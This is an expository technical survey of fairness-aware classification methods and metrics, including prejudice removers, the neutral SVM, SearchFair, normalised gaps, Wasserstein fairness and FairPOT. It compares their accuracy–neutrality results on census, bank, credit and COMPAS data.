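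Kamishima and colleagues also adapted reject-option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012. The original method changes the two groups' cut-offs symmetrically. If the cut-off for men rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the one for women falls to 0.4. The adapted version lets the two cut-offs move independently and extends the idea to any classifier that produces a score. It trains one model per group and adds a constant, or offset, to each group's scores. For each possible acceptance rate, it finds the offsets that give both groups that rate on the training data, then keeps the rate that fits the recorded labels best. Only the offsets change, so the models don't need retraining.

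They tested the methods on a version of Adult, a US census dataset, with 15,696 people, and on Dutch census data with 60,420. They also ran a test on synthetic data for which they knew the unbiased labels.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap (points) | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 86.2% | 17.2 | 81.9% | 17.1 |
| Original prejudice remover | 81.4% | 5.6 | 79.0% | 16.1 |
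| Modified prejudice remover | 82.8% | 0.8 | 71.6% | 0.1 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 82.5% | 0.0 | 75.7% | −0.3 |
| Logistic regression with group offsets | 84.0% | 0.0 | 77.8% | −0.1 |

Plain logistic regression is the only method in the table that does not use sex when making decisions. This probably has little effect on its accuracy, since adding sex to logistic regression raised accuracy by only 0.1 points in the 2012 experiments.

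### Which methods dominate on each dataset

On Adult, logistic regression with group offsets dominates two-naive-Bayes and both prejudice removers, though its gap equals that of two-naive-Bayes to three decimal places. Plain logistic regression is not dominated because it is the most accurate. Two-naive-Bayes and the modified prejudice remover each dominate the original prejudice remover. Neither dominates the other, because the modified prejudice remover is 0.3 points more accurate but has a slightly larger gap.

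The original prejudice remover did even worse than its gap of 5.6 points suggests. The gap shrank mainly because the classifier accepted only 5% of people, although 23.5% have high incomes. If about two thirds of the people are men, as in other versions of this data, it accepted roughly 6.9% of the men and 1.3% of the women. That would make a man more than five times as likely as a woman to be accepted, compared with about three and a half times under plain logistic regression.

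On the Dutch data, group offsets again dominate both two-naive-Bayes and the modified prejudice remover, though they tie with the latter on the gap. None of the other four methods dominates the original prejudice remover, which is more accurate than the neutral methods and has a gap one point smaller than plain logistic regression. But a plain support vector machine, a standard classifier with no adjustment for neutrality, does dominate it, with 81.7% accuracy and a gap of 15.8 points in the same experiment.

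Group offsets have an advantage over two-naive-Bayes partly because they start from logistic regression, which was more accurate than naive Bayes before any adjustment, by 4.2 points on Adult and 3.2 on the Dutch data. They also benefit from being free to change the acceptance rate. On Adult, the offset method accepted 16.9% of people, while two-naive-Bayes accepted 23.4%, almost exactly the recorded share. When Kamishima and colleagues required the offset method to match the recorded share too, its lead fell from 1.5 points to 0.8 on Adult and from 2.1 to 1.7 on the Dutch data.

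On Adult, two-naive-Bayes was also both more accurate and more neutral than plain naive Bayes, which was 82.0% accurate with a gap of 34.8 points. It was more accurate because plain naive Bayes accepted far too many people (32.3%), and lowering the acceptance rate to the recorded level corrected some of those mistakes. On the Dutch data, where plain naive Bayes already had about the right acceptance rate, closing the gap reduced accuracy by three points.

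The naive Bayes results are the best evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of independence. Kamishima and colleagues compared the version with equal priors to one that chose the priors by checking actual decisions, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The gap fell from 16.0 points to 0.2 on Adult and from 34.6 to −0.2 on the Dutch data. The two prejudice removers are harder to compare, because the original used η = 30 and the modified version η = 10,000. The stronger penalty may explain some of the improvement, but the original could not have used it, because above about η = 100 the original put everyone in the same class.

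The modified prejudice remover was 71.6% accurate on the Dutch data, but group offsets achieved the same gap with 77.8% accuracy, so reaching that gap doesn't require accuracy as low as the prejudice remover's. The prejudice remover gave the positive label to 63.5% of people when only 47.6% have it, so the search probably found poor weights. Kamishima and colleagues report that large values of η made the objective hard to optimise and the results unstable.

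## The neutral support vector machine: AUC against neutrality on four datasets

Kamishima and colleagues had trouble training their modified prejudice remover because its penalty gave the search no slope to follow. Three years earlier, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2014) had proposed a way around this problem in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*. Their penalty is convex, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. They also wanted a guarantee that a classifier trained to be neutral would stay neutral for people outside the training data. Neither two-naive-Bayes nor the prejudice remover had such a guarantee.

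The neutral support vector machine (SVM) had the best AUC on almost all of the four datasets tested. However, its neutrality measure can give a perfect score to a classifier that accepts men three times as often as women, and its guarantee puts no useful limit even on that measure.

### Agreement, disagreement and a convex penalty

The framework uses two functions. The target hypothesis f turns a person's features x into a score, and the decision is yes if the score is positive. The viewpoint hypothesis g predicts the protected attribute, as +1 or −1, from the same features. Fukuchi and Sakuma allow g to be a prediction because a company may not collect its applicants' ethnicity but could infer it from their addresses and work histories. In the experiments, the viewpoint is a recorded attribute such as sex. The function g is used only during training, because f alone makes the decisions.

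The formula for neutrality risk is

neutrality risk = | share of people for whom f and g agree − share for whom they disagree |

In the example of the ten loan applicants, group A is coded as +1 and group B as −1. The lender accepts four people in group A and rejects three in group B, which makes seven agreements and three disagreements, so the neutrality risk is 0.4. The risk uses an absolute value because a classifier that always disagreed with g would reveal the group just as well as one that always agreed.

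Empirical risk minimization is the ordinary way to train a classifier: choose the one with the lowest average loss on the training data, usually with an extra penalty on complexity. The neutralized version minimises

training loss + complexity penalty + η × neutrality risk

where η is the neutralization parameter. In this form the problem is hard to solve, because neutrality risk jumps when someone's decision changes and is flat everywhere else.

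Fukuchi and Sakuma replace it in two steps. Agreement and disagreement add up to 1, so neutrality risk is twice the larger share minus 1, and it is enough to reduce the larger share. They then replace the two shares with averages of hinge functions, which change gradually with the score. Writing v for the value of g, the averages are

H₁ = average of max(0, 1 − v·f(x))

H₂ = average of max(0, 1 + v·f(x))

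H₁ is large when f and g tend to disagree, and H₂ is large when they tend to agree. The penalty is η times the larger of the two. This surrogate, or stand-in, for neutrality risk is convex.

A support vector machine already uses a hinge function as its loss. In the linear version, the score is f(x) = w·x + b, and the loss for a person with label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. The neutral SVM adds the penalty:

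Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + η × max( Σ max(0, 1 − v·f(x)), Σ max(0, 1 + v·f(x)) )

Each sum runs over everyone in the training data, and the middle term discourages large weights. Fukuchi and Sakuma also derived a version for curved decision boundaries, but their comparison with other methods used the linear one.

### Why more neutrality cannot lower the training loss

Let R(f) be the training loss, including the penalty on large weights, and let C(f) be the surrogate. Suppose f̄ minimises R alone and f̂ minimises R + ηC. No classifier has a lower R than f̄, so R(f̂) ≥ R(f̄). No classifier has a lower total than f̂, so

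R(f̂) + η·C(f̂) ≤ R(f̄) + η·C(f̄)

Rearranging this and combining it with the first inequality gives

0 ≤ R(f̂) − R(f̄) ≤ η × [C(f̄) − C(f̂)]

Adding the penalty therefore can't lower the training loss, and the loss it adds is at most η times the reduction in the surrogate. Comparing two values of η in the same way shows that as η rises, the training loss never falls and the surrogate never rises.

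This inequality applies to the training loss and the surrogate on the training data, whereas the plots show AUC and neutrality risk on test data. Fukuchi and Sakuma cite it as their reason for removing points that another setting of the same method dominates. But if it held for the plotted measures, no setting would be better than another on both, so there would be almost nothing to remove. Removing points after seeing the test results also favours methods with many settings over two-naive-Bayes, which has only one.

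### The results on four datasets

Besides two-naive-Bayes and the prejudice remover, the comparison included η-neutral logistic regression. Fukuchi, Kamishima and Sakuma (2015) describe this method in *Prediction with Model-Based Neutrality*, which they first presented in 2013. Predictions are η-neutral if, for every prediction y and group v,

P(y, v) / [P(y) × P(v)] ≤ 1 + η

The ratio is always 1 under independence. Among the ten loan applicants, 30% are rejected members of group B, but under independence the share would be 40% × 50% = 20%. The ratio is therefore 1.5, so the lender's decisions are η-neutral only if η is at least 0.5. A smaller η is stricter here, unlike in the neutral SVM. In *Theoretical Analyses of Learning under Fairness*, Fukuchi (2018) proves that the parity gap of η-neutral predictions is at most η.

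The method fits an ordinary logistic regression subject to this condition. The condition isn't convex, so the search may miss the best solution. Like the original prejudice remover's penalty, the condition applies to average probabilities instead of decisions.

The four datasets were Adult (16,281 US census records), Dutch (60,420 census records), Bank (45,211 customers, labeled by whether they took out a term deposit) and German (1,000 credit records). The protected attribute was sex in the two census datasets, having a loan in Bank, and being a foreign worker in German. Fukuchi and Sakuma used five-fold cross-validation, while Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold. They first tuned the complexity penalty without any neutrality penalty, then varied the neutralization parameter.

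On Bank and German, the neutral SVM dominated the other three methods. On Adult and Dutch, the prejudice remover and η-neutral logistic regression had about the same neutrality risk as the neutral SVM but a lower AUC. Two-naive-Bayes had the lowest neutrality risk on Dutch, so no other method dominated it there. On the other three datasets it was less neutral than the other methods, and its AUC was generally lower too.

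The caption of the plots is inconsistent with the text. The caption puts AUC on the vertical axis and neutrality risk on the horizontal one, which would place the best results in the top left, but the text places them at the bottom right. AUC is almost certainly on the horizontal axis, because the caption also describes the rightmost line as the limit of classification performance and the bottom line as the limit of neutrality, which fits the text. Fukuchi's thesis reprints the plots with the same contradiction.

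Fukuchi and Sakuma suggest that the neutral SVM did well because SVMs classify better than naive Bayes and logistic regression. If so, the plots mainly compare the underlying classifiers and give little evidence about which neutrality penalty is best. A cleaner test would add the neutral SVM's penalty to logistic regression, which the framework allows. Their explanation is also doubtful for the Dutch data. Kamishima and colleagues later found a plain SVM slightly less accurate than plain logistic regression on that data, although a ranking by AUC could differ.

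### How neutrality risk differs from the parity gap

Let p be the share of people in the first group, and let a₁ and a₀ be the acceptance rates in the first and second groups. The agreements are the accepted members of the first group and the rejected members of the second, so

neutrality risk = | p(2a₁ − 1) − (1 − p)(2a₀ − 1) |

If the groups are the same size, the neutrality risk equals the parity gap, which is why both are 0.4 for the ten loan applicants. With unequal groups, the two measures can conflict. Suppose two thirds of people are men. A classifier that accepts 30% of the men and 10% of the women has a neutrality risk of 0, a perfect score, while one that accepts 20% of each group has a risk of 0.2.

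The first of these classifiers closely resembles the real census data. A classifier that reproduced the labels in Calders and Verwer's training records would match sex for 16,254 people and differ for 16,307. Its neutrality risk would be 0.002, so by that measure the recorded incomes are almost perfectly neutral before any correction, even though the classifier's parity gap would be 19.6 points.

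The reason is easier to see with the overall acceptance rate a and the signed gap d = a₁ − a₀:

neutrality risk = | 4p(1 − p)·d + (2p − 1)(2a − 1) |

The first term is the parity gap, scaled down when the groups differ in size. The second doesn't depend on the gap, and is zero only if the groups are the same size or the classifier accepts exactly half of everyone. In the census data, men are the majority and fewer than half of people have high incomes, so the second term is negative and offsets a gap in favour of men.

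The next table applies the formula to the four datasets, using the group and label shares from Fukuchi's thesis. The fourth column gives the neutrality risk of a perfectly neutral classifier whose acceptance rate in both groups equals the share of positive labels.

| Dataset | Share in first group | Share with positive label | Neutrality risk when the gap is zero | Weight on the gap, 4p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
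| Adult | 66.7% | 23.6% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | 50.1% | 52.4% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank | 16.0% | 11.7% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| German | 3.7% | 30.0% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

On Bank, accepting 11.7% of each group gives a neutrality risk of 0.52. Accepting half of the customers without a loan and none of those with one gives a lower risk, 0.16, even though the acceptance rates differ by 50 points. The mismatch is worse on the German data because the smaller group has only 37 people. Accepting 30% of each group gives a neutrality risk of 0.37, while accepting half of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one gives 0.037, again with a 50-point difference in acceptance rates.

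A method can also lower its neutrality risk on Bank by accepting about half of all customers. The neutral SVM can do this in training by adjusting the constant b. Changing b alone has no effect on AUC, which ignores the threshold, so the plot would not show any loss in accuracy. Only 11.7% of customers took the deposit, so a classifier that accepts half of all customers can be at most 61.7% accurate, compared with 88.3% for one that rejects everyone.

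Even if two-naive-Bayes closed the parity gap completely and matched the share of positive labels, its neutrality risk would still be about 0.18 on Adult, 0.52 on Bank and 0.37 on German. It was the most neutral method only on Dutch, which is also the only dataset where neutrality risk and the parity gap nearly coincide.

On Adult, the measure probably explains why two-naive-Bayes looked less neutral than the others, but it can't be the whole explanation on Bank and German. Fukuchi also compared methods using accuracy and two measures that are zero only under independence, one of them based on mutual information. In that comparison, two-naive-Bayes was still less neutral on Bank and German than a plain naive Bayes classifier without the protected attribute. Fukuchi suggests that the small size of one group may be the cause.

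In the same tests, η-neutral logistic regression dominated the prejudice remover on Adult and Dutch. It was the only method to become much more neutral on Bank, and its accuracy fell by at most 5% on Adult, Dutch and Bank. It failed on German, where it was less neutral than a logistic regression that left out the protected attribute. Fukuchi did not include the neutral SVM in these tests, so the evidence that the neutral SVM dominates on Bank and German comes only from measurements of neutrality risk.

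### Covariance as a repair

In another 2014 paper, *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Covariance-based Neutrality Risk*, Fukuchi and Sakuma penalise the covariance between the classifier's outputs and the protected attribute. Covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. For yes-or-no decisions coded as +1 and −1, the product of the averages is the second term in the formula above, so subtracting it leaves 4p(1 − p)·d, which is zero only when the parity gap is zero. The classifier with acceptance rates of 30% and 10% now scores 0.18, and the one that accepts 20% of each group scores 0.

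Covariance therefore fixes the main fault in the measure, but it still weights the gap. On the German data, a gap of 50 points would add only 0.07 to the penalty before multiplication by η, so the same η would have much less effect there than on the Dutch data.

A further problem is that the penalty stays convex in training only if the outputs are scores instead of decisions. The covariance is then zero whenever the two groups have the same average score, but Kamishima and colleagues showed that their acceptance rates can still be very different.

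In *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences* (2015), Fukuchi and Sakuma acknowledge that their first analysis can't be extended beyond neutrality risk. They instead use a family of measures that compare the joint distribution of prediction and group with the distribution expected if the two were independent. One of these measures, total variation, equals 4p(1 − p)·|d| for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, so it agrees with the covariance of the decisions.

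### What the guarantee covers

The neutral SVM's guarantee concerns the difference between the training data and the population from which it comes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the chosen class satisfies

surrogate in the population ≤ surrogate in the training data + 2L × complexity + c × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of training records and L is the steepest slope of the hinge function, which is 1. Complexity means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well classifiers in the class can match labels assigned by coin tosses. c is the largest value the hinge function can take, which is finite only if the scores are bounded. If they lie between −1 and 1, c is 2, and at 95% confidence the last term is about 0.02 for 16,281 records and 0.09 for 1,000.

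Fukuchi and Sakuma checked the rate on synthetic data with ten random features. They generated the label and the protected attribute from two weighted sums of the features that shared one weight, which made the label and the attribute correlated. The difference in neutrality between training and test data shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grew, for η = 0.1, 1 and 10. The experiment supports the predicted rate, but it can't show that the surrogate is a good substitute for neutrality risk.

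The surrogate is never less than 1. For any given person, let z = v·f(x). The two hinge values, max(0, 1 − z) and max(0, 1 + z), add up to 2 if z is between −1 and 1, and to more than 2 otherwise. H₁ and H₂ therefore add up to at least 2, so the larger of them is at least 1.

This makes the guarantee useless as a limit on neutrality risk. A hinge average is never smaller than the share it replaces, so

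neutrality risk ≤ 2 × surrogate − 1

Since the surrogate is at least 1, the right-hand side of the inequality is too. Neutrality risk can't exceed 1, so the inequality doesn't restrict it. For the ten loan applicants, subtracting 0.5 from each score to put the threshold at zero gives H₁ = 0.867 and H₂ = 1.133. The bound on neutrality risk is then 1.27, while the actual value is 0.4.

The neutrality risk can also be high when the surrogate is close to 1. As with penalties on average scores, this happens when the two groups' scores fall just on opposite sides of the threshold. If everyone in group A scores 0.01 and everyone in group B scores −0.01, the surrogate is 1.01, almost the lowest possible, but the neutrality risk is 1.

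Fukuchi and Sakuma also prove a limit for the classifier their method chooses. For the hinge function, the limit is 1 + 1/η plus the same two terms for complexity and sample size. The proof compares the chosen classifier with one that gives everyone a score of zero, for which the surrogate is exactly 1. Raising η therefore lowers the limit towards 1 but not below it.

No other convex function would solve this. Any convex function at least as large as the yes-or-no count it replaces must be at least 1 at zero, so its values at z and −z add up to at least 2, as with the hinge. The penalty may still make a classifier more neutral in practice, but only checking the actual decisions can show whether it has.

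### Later evidence on relaxed constraints

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several later methods that replace the parity gap with something easier to optimise. The simplest, a linear relaxation, uses the score f(x) instead of the yes-or-no decision and compares the groups' average scores, much as a covariance penalty on scores does. Adding a constant to every score changes both averages equally, so the relaxed constraint stays the same while people cross the threshold and the parity gap changes. They illustrate this with two parallel decision boundaries that satisfy the relaxed constraint equally well but have different parity gaps.

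Linear relaxations are especially unreliable with flexible classifiers. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with curved boundaries on 1,000 Adult records and varied how strictly they enforced the relaxed constraint. When the penalty on complexity was weak, stricter enforcement had no effect on the real gap between groups. A flexible classifier can equalise the groups' average scores by giving a few people extreme scores, while leaving nearly everyone's decision unchanged.

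Hinge functions gave no better guarantee. Wu, Zhang and Wu used one convex bound for gaps in favour of the first group and another for gaps in favour of the second. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both constraints if the permitted gap in each direction was 1.13 or less. A parity gap can't exceed 1, so the method couldn't guarantee anything useful. The arithmetic resembles that of the neutral SVM, because the two hinge bounds add up to at least 2 and so can't both be below 1.

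Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses a convex penalty but doesn't rely on it to measure neutrality. Like two-naive-Bayes, it succeeds because it checks the classifier's actual decisions. It trains a classifier with a given penalty weight, measures the parity gap in the decisions and adjusts the weight. If the first group is ahead without a penalty and the second is ahead with a large one, some weight in between should give a gap of zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that such a weight exists under fairly mild technical conditions, and SearchFair looks for it by repeatedly halving the interval.

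On six real datasets, SearchFair's gap was always close to zero. Only a non-convex method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan matched it. The linear relaxations gave reasonably small gaps on Adult and Dutch with linear classifiers, but not with flexible ones.

On Adult, every method that closed the gap gave nearly everyone the same prediction, so a small gap did not always mean a useful classifier. Lohaus and colleagues had removed sex from the features, which makes the task harder. But Kamiran and Calders's nearest-neighbour classifier also left out sex, and it nearly closed the gap on US census data with a modest loss of accuracy.

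## How the acceptance rate and the choice of measure change the plot

A classifier that gives nearly everyone the same prediction has a small gap between groups, even if nobody designed it to be neutral. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) tested how far this effect alone can move a point on the plot. Žliobaitė trained one logistic regression on half of the Adult data, without sex as an input, scored the other half, and then moved the cut-off from 0 to 1.

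With the cut-off at 1, the model rejects everyone, so the gap is zero and accuracy is 75.3%, the share of people with low incomes. With the cut-off at 0, it accepts everyone, so the gap is again zero and accuracy is 24.7%. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, a model of this kind accepted 20.1% of people, with 84.9% accuracy and a gap of 17.6 points. These points all come from the same scores, although plotted together they look like a trade-off between accuracy and neutrality.

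Other fairness measures also depend on the cut-off. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the cut-off brought the difference between groups in false-positive rates close to zero and the difference in false-negative rates close to one, so the same model could look almost perfectly fair or almost as unfair as possible, depending on the measure.

### Normalised accuracy and normalised gaps

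Žliobaitė's remedy is to compare each classifier with what is possible at its own acceptance rate. Let a be the acceptance rate, b the share of people with a positive label, and p the share who belong to the favoured group. A classifier that accepts people at random has accuracy

R = b·a + (1 − b)(1 − a)

Normalised accuracy, known as Cohen's kappa, is (accuracy − R) / (1 − R). It is 0 for random decisions and 1 for perfect ones.

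The gap is largest when a classifier accepts everyone in the favoured group before anyone in the other group. Its size is then

largest possible gap = min( a/p, (1 − a)/(1 − p) )

and the normalised gap is the actual gap divided by this maximum. Žliobaitė recommends comparing raw accuracy and raw gaps only when every classifier's acceptance rate equals the rate in the data. Otherwise, the comparison should use the normalised measures.

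The choice matters for two classifiers that Žliobaitė trained on massaged data, in which borderline men and women had swapped labels:

| | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Kappa | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 24.7% | 100% | 19.9 | 100% | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression, with sex | 20.2% | 84.9% | 18.3 | 56.7% | 61.4% |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 | 43.3% | 29.7% |
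| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 | 53.9% | 21.3% |

On the raw measures, neither massaged classifier dominates, because the gap for naive Bayes is 0.1 points smaller. That difference is probably noise, but it makes naive Bayes look at least as neutral. However, naive Bayes accepts far fewer people, so its gap could not have exceeded about 23 points, compared with about 32 for logistic regression. On the normalised measures, logistic regression dominates.

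The second row shows a similar reversal. Ordinary logistic regression has a smaller raw gap than the recorded labels but a larger normalised one, so it amplifies the discrimination in the data.

The normalised gap is easier to interpret as a ratio. If r is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, and the overall rate is below the men's share of the population, the formula simplifies to

normalised gap = p(1 − r) / (p + (1 − p)r)

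The normalised gap depends on the two groups' acceptance rates only through their ratio, r. Massaged naive Bayes accepts men about 1.6 times as often as women, and massaged logistic regression about 1.4 times as often. If a classifier randomly rejected half the people it would have accepted, its raw gap would halve, but the ratio and the normalised gap would stay the same. The original prejudice remover accepted only 5% of people on the Adult dataset, but its gap was about three quarters of the largest possible at that acceptance rate.

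The trade-off remains after normalising. For a perfect classifier with a fixed acceptance rate, Žliobaitė found that kappa falls linearly as the normalised gap shrinks. On the Adult data the slope is about 0.43, so closing the whole gap reduces kappa by about 23 points.

Žliobaitė also plotted the massaged classifiers at every acceptance rate. At many rates massaging only roughly removed the gap, and at some it overshot and favoured women. A single point on the plot is therefore weak evidence of how neutral a classifier will be if the lender later changes the number of loans it grants.

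### AUC against a gap at one threshold

Researchers often use AUC when nobody has chosen a cut-off. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, mention managers who each apply their own threshold and banks that use the score to set an interest rate. But a parity gap requires a specific cut-off, so a plot of AUC against the gap at 0.5 combines a property of the ranking with a property of one decision rule. The 2014 plots for the neutral support vector machine, which use a related measure, do the same.

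Using AUC to measure accuracy creates a loophole, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change AUC, but it can change who is above the cut-off. Suppose the lender with ten applicants subtracts 0.45 from every score. The highest score is now 0.47, so nobody gets a loan and the gap is zero, but AUC is still 0.84.

In a real attempt at neutrality, by contrast, the lender subtracts 0.15 from group A's scores and adds 0.10 to group B's. This has the same effect as the cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.40 in the original example.

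| | Loans | Accuracy | AUC | Gap at 0.5 (points) | Gap averaged over thresholds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6 | 90% | 0.84 | 40 | 26.6 |
| All scores lowered by 0.45 | 0 | 50% | 0.84 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Group offsets | 6 | 70% | 0.84 | 0 | 6.4 |

The last two rows are the same point on a plot of AUC against the gap at 0.5, even though one lender makes three loans in each group and the other makes none.

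One solution is to hold the acceptance rate constant. If the lender must make six loans, the lowered scores select the same six people as the original scores, so the gap is 40 points again. With the group offsets, the gap is still zero. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) includes a looser, optional constraint that keeps the overall acceptance rate within a set range to rule out accepting or rejecting everyone.

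Fixing the threshold is a weaker safeguard. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* sets the threshold before training, based on the costs of errors or a regulatory rule, and uses the same one for every method. This stops researchers from choosing a threshold afterwards to make their results look better, but a method can still accept fewer people by lowering everyone's scores.

### Neutrality at every threshold

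The other solution is to measure the gap at all thresholds. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) define strong demographic parity as independence between the score itself and the protected attribute. When this holds, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the gap is zero at any cut-off the lender chooses.

They measure departure from this standard by averaging the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They prove that, for two groups, this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. When the groups are the same size, the distance is easy to calculate by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. For the ten applicants, the differences are 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.37 and 0.18, which average 0.266.

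Closing the gap in acceptance rates at one threshold can widen it at others. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, Jiang and colleagues added a constant to each age group's scores to equalise acceptance rates at a threshold of 0.5. They measured disparity by adding up how far each of the five groups' acceptance rates was from the overall rate. At 0.5, this total fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but its average over all thresholds rose from 0.134 to 0.367. This is probably because most customers had very low scores, so adding a constant to one group's scores lifted all its low-scoring customers above those in other groups, creating large gaps at low thresholds.

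Jiang and colleagues' own post-processing method instead maps each person's rank within their group to the score at that rank in a shared distribution. It reduced the total to 0.016 at a threshold of 0.5 and to 0.020 on average across thresholds, and raised the error rate from 9.4% to 10.0%. A blind version of their training penalty lowered the average further, to 0.006, but its error rate was 11.4%, about the same as for rejecting everyone.

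In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) plot AUC against the average gap, which they call the area under the discrimination curve, so both axes cover all thresholds.

Changing the measure in this way can also change which method performs best. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) predicted employment from US survey data and compared two ways of making a neural network neutral between men and women. One penalised the difference between men's and women's average scores. The other, adversarial training, trained a second network to predict a person's sex from the score, and trained the first network to make that prediction less accurate.

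| | Accuracy | Gap at 0.5 (points) | Gap averaged over thresholds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.8% | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Penalty on average scores | 81.6% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial training | 77.7% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty dominates adversarial training, although their gaps are nearly equal. When the gap is averaged over all thresholds, adversarial training is much more neutral, so neither method dominates. Han and colleagues prove that the difference in average scores is never larger than the average gap. It can be much smaller, because one group's lead at some thresholds cancels the other group's lead at others. The penalty can therefore reduce the difference in average scores through this cancellation, without closing the gaps at individual thresholds.

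Cerrato and colleagues warn that the average gap can hide large gaps at particular thresholds. The ten applicants have an average gap of 26.6 points, but a lender using a threshold of 0.6 would see a gap of 60 points.

The average gap also depends on the scale of the scores, which is a more serious problem. Dividing all ten scores by ten would reduce the gap to 2.7 points without changing the ranking or AUC. A method could therefore look more neutral just by compressing its scores. Han and colleagues argue that a good measure should not change under such rescaling. They propose the area between the two groups' density curves, which meets this requirement but is harder to estimate from limited data.

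Averaging over acceptance rates instead of thresholds also avoids the problem, because it uses only the ranking. Averaged over every number of loans from one to ten, the gap is 34 points with the original scores and 10 with the group offsets, however the scores are rescaled.

### Cross-group AUC

Some recent plots keep AUC on one axis but replace the parity gap with a different kind of fairness measure. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines the cross-group AUC from group a to group b as the probability that a random positive case from a has a higher score than a random negative case from b. The cross-group AUC disparity is the difference between this probability and its value when a and b are swapped.

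In a test on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, a model gave higher scores to people it rated less likely to reoffend. A Black defendant who did not reoffend scored higher than a white defendant who committed a violent offence in 60.4% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. The ordinary AUC within each group did not show this gap, and was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). Passing one group's scores through an S-shaped curve brought the two cross-group figures to 72.4% and 71.6%, while overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730.

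Unlike neutrality, the disparity depends on the true labels. A perfect classifier ranks every positive case above every negative one, so it has zero disparity and satisfies equalized odds even when it isn't neutral. Kallus and Zhou note that treating the disparity as unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of misranking, whatever their group.

### FairPOT

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, reduce this disparity by adjusting only part of one group's scores. The method works on any finished model but needs the protected attribute at decision time. It has four steps:

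1. Score the training data and find the disadvantaged group, whose positive cases more often rank below the other group's negative cases.
2. Match that group's scores to the other group's by optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance moved. For single numbers, this means matching them in rank order.
3. Replace the top share λ of the disadvantaged group's scores with their matches, and leave the rest alone.
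4. Adjust new people's scores by interpolating between the nearest training scores.

Nothing changes when λ is 0, and the whole distribution moves when λ is 1. Liu and colleagues start with the highest-scoring people because they are the most likely to be true positives, so raising their scores corrects misrankings without raising many negative cases.

Among the ten applicants, group B is disadvantaged because its repayers outrank group A's non-repayers in only half of the pairs, while group A's repayers always outrank group B's non-repayers. Setting λ to 0.4 raises applicant 6's score from 0.72 to 0.92 and applicant 7's from 0.55 to 0.81. With ties counted as half, the disparity falls from 0.50 to 0.125 and AUC rises from 0.84 to 0.90. But the parity gap at a cut-off of 0.5 is still 40 points, because both applicants were already above the cut-off.

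When λ is 1, the two groups have identical scores, so the gap is zero at every threshold. AUC falls to 0.82, and a disparity of about 0.10 remains, now in favour of group B. Full neutrality therefore does not guarantee equal cross-group AUC.

Liu and colleagues tested FairPOT on four datasets, using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, as the underlying model:

| Dataset | Records | Disadvantaged group | Positive rate in that group | Positive rate in the other group | AUC before adjustment |
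|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3,000 | Group b | about 10% | about 30% | 0.731 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | Over 25 | 11.4% | 25.6% | 0.931 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Women | 35.7% | 47.3% | 0.704 |
| Autism diagnosis | 43,945 | Female patients | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.773 |

They varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and plotted AUC against the disparity, averaged over 20 runs. On the first three datasets, FairPOT's curve dominated those of Kallus and Zhou's S-shaped adjustment, Jiang and colleagues' Wasserstein post-processing, and xOrder, which reorders people across groups to balance AUC and disparity. On the autism data, FairPOT was ahead over most of the curve, but the Wasserstein method reached a lower disparity while losing substantial AUC. FairPOT was also faster than xOrder, taking 54 seconds against 277 on the bank data, though the Wasserstein method took less than a tenth of a second.

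Like Fukuchi and Sakuma, Liu and colleagues removed dominated settings after seeing the test results, which again favours the method with more settings (eleven for FairPOT, one for the Wasserstein method). The choice of axis also favours FairPOT, because the Wasserstein method aims to equalise the groups' whole score distributions and the plot does not measure how well it does so. Partial transport leaves most of the lower scores unequal, so a plot of AUC against the average parity gap could well rank the two methods differently.

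Liu and colleagues also adapted FairPOT to screening, where only the highest scores matter. They measured AUC and disparity among the top 30% of scores, or the top 10% for autism. On the three real datasets, both measures improved on the original XGBoost model across almost the whole curve. Some of that improvement came from a new model they trained to rank the top scores well. On the autism data, this training raised the partial AUC from 0.633 to 0.749 before FairPOT adjusted any scores.

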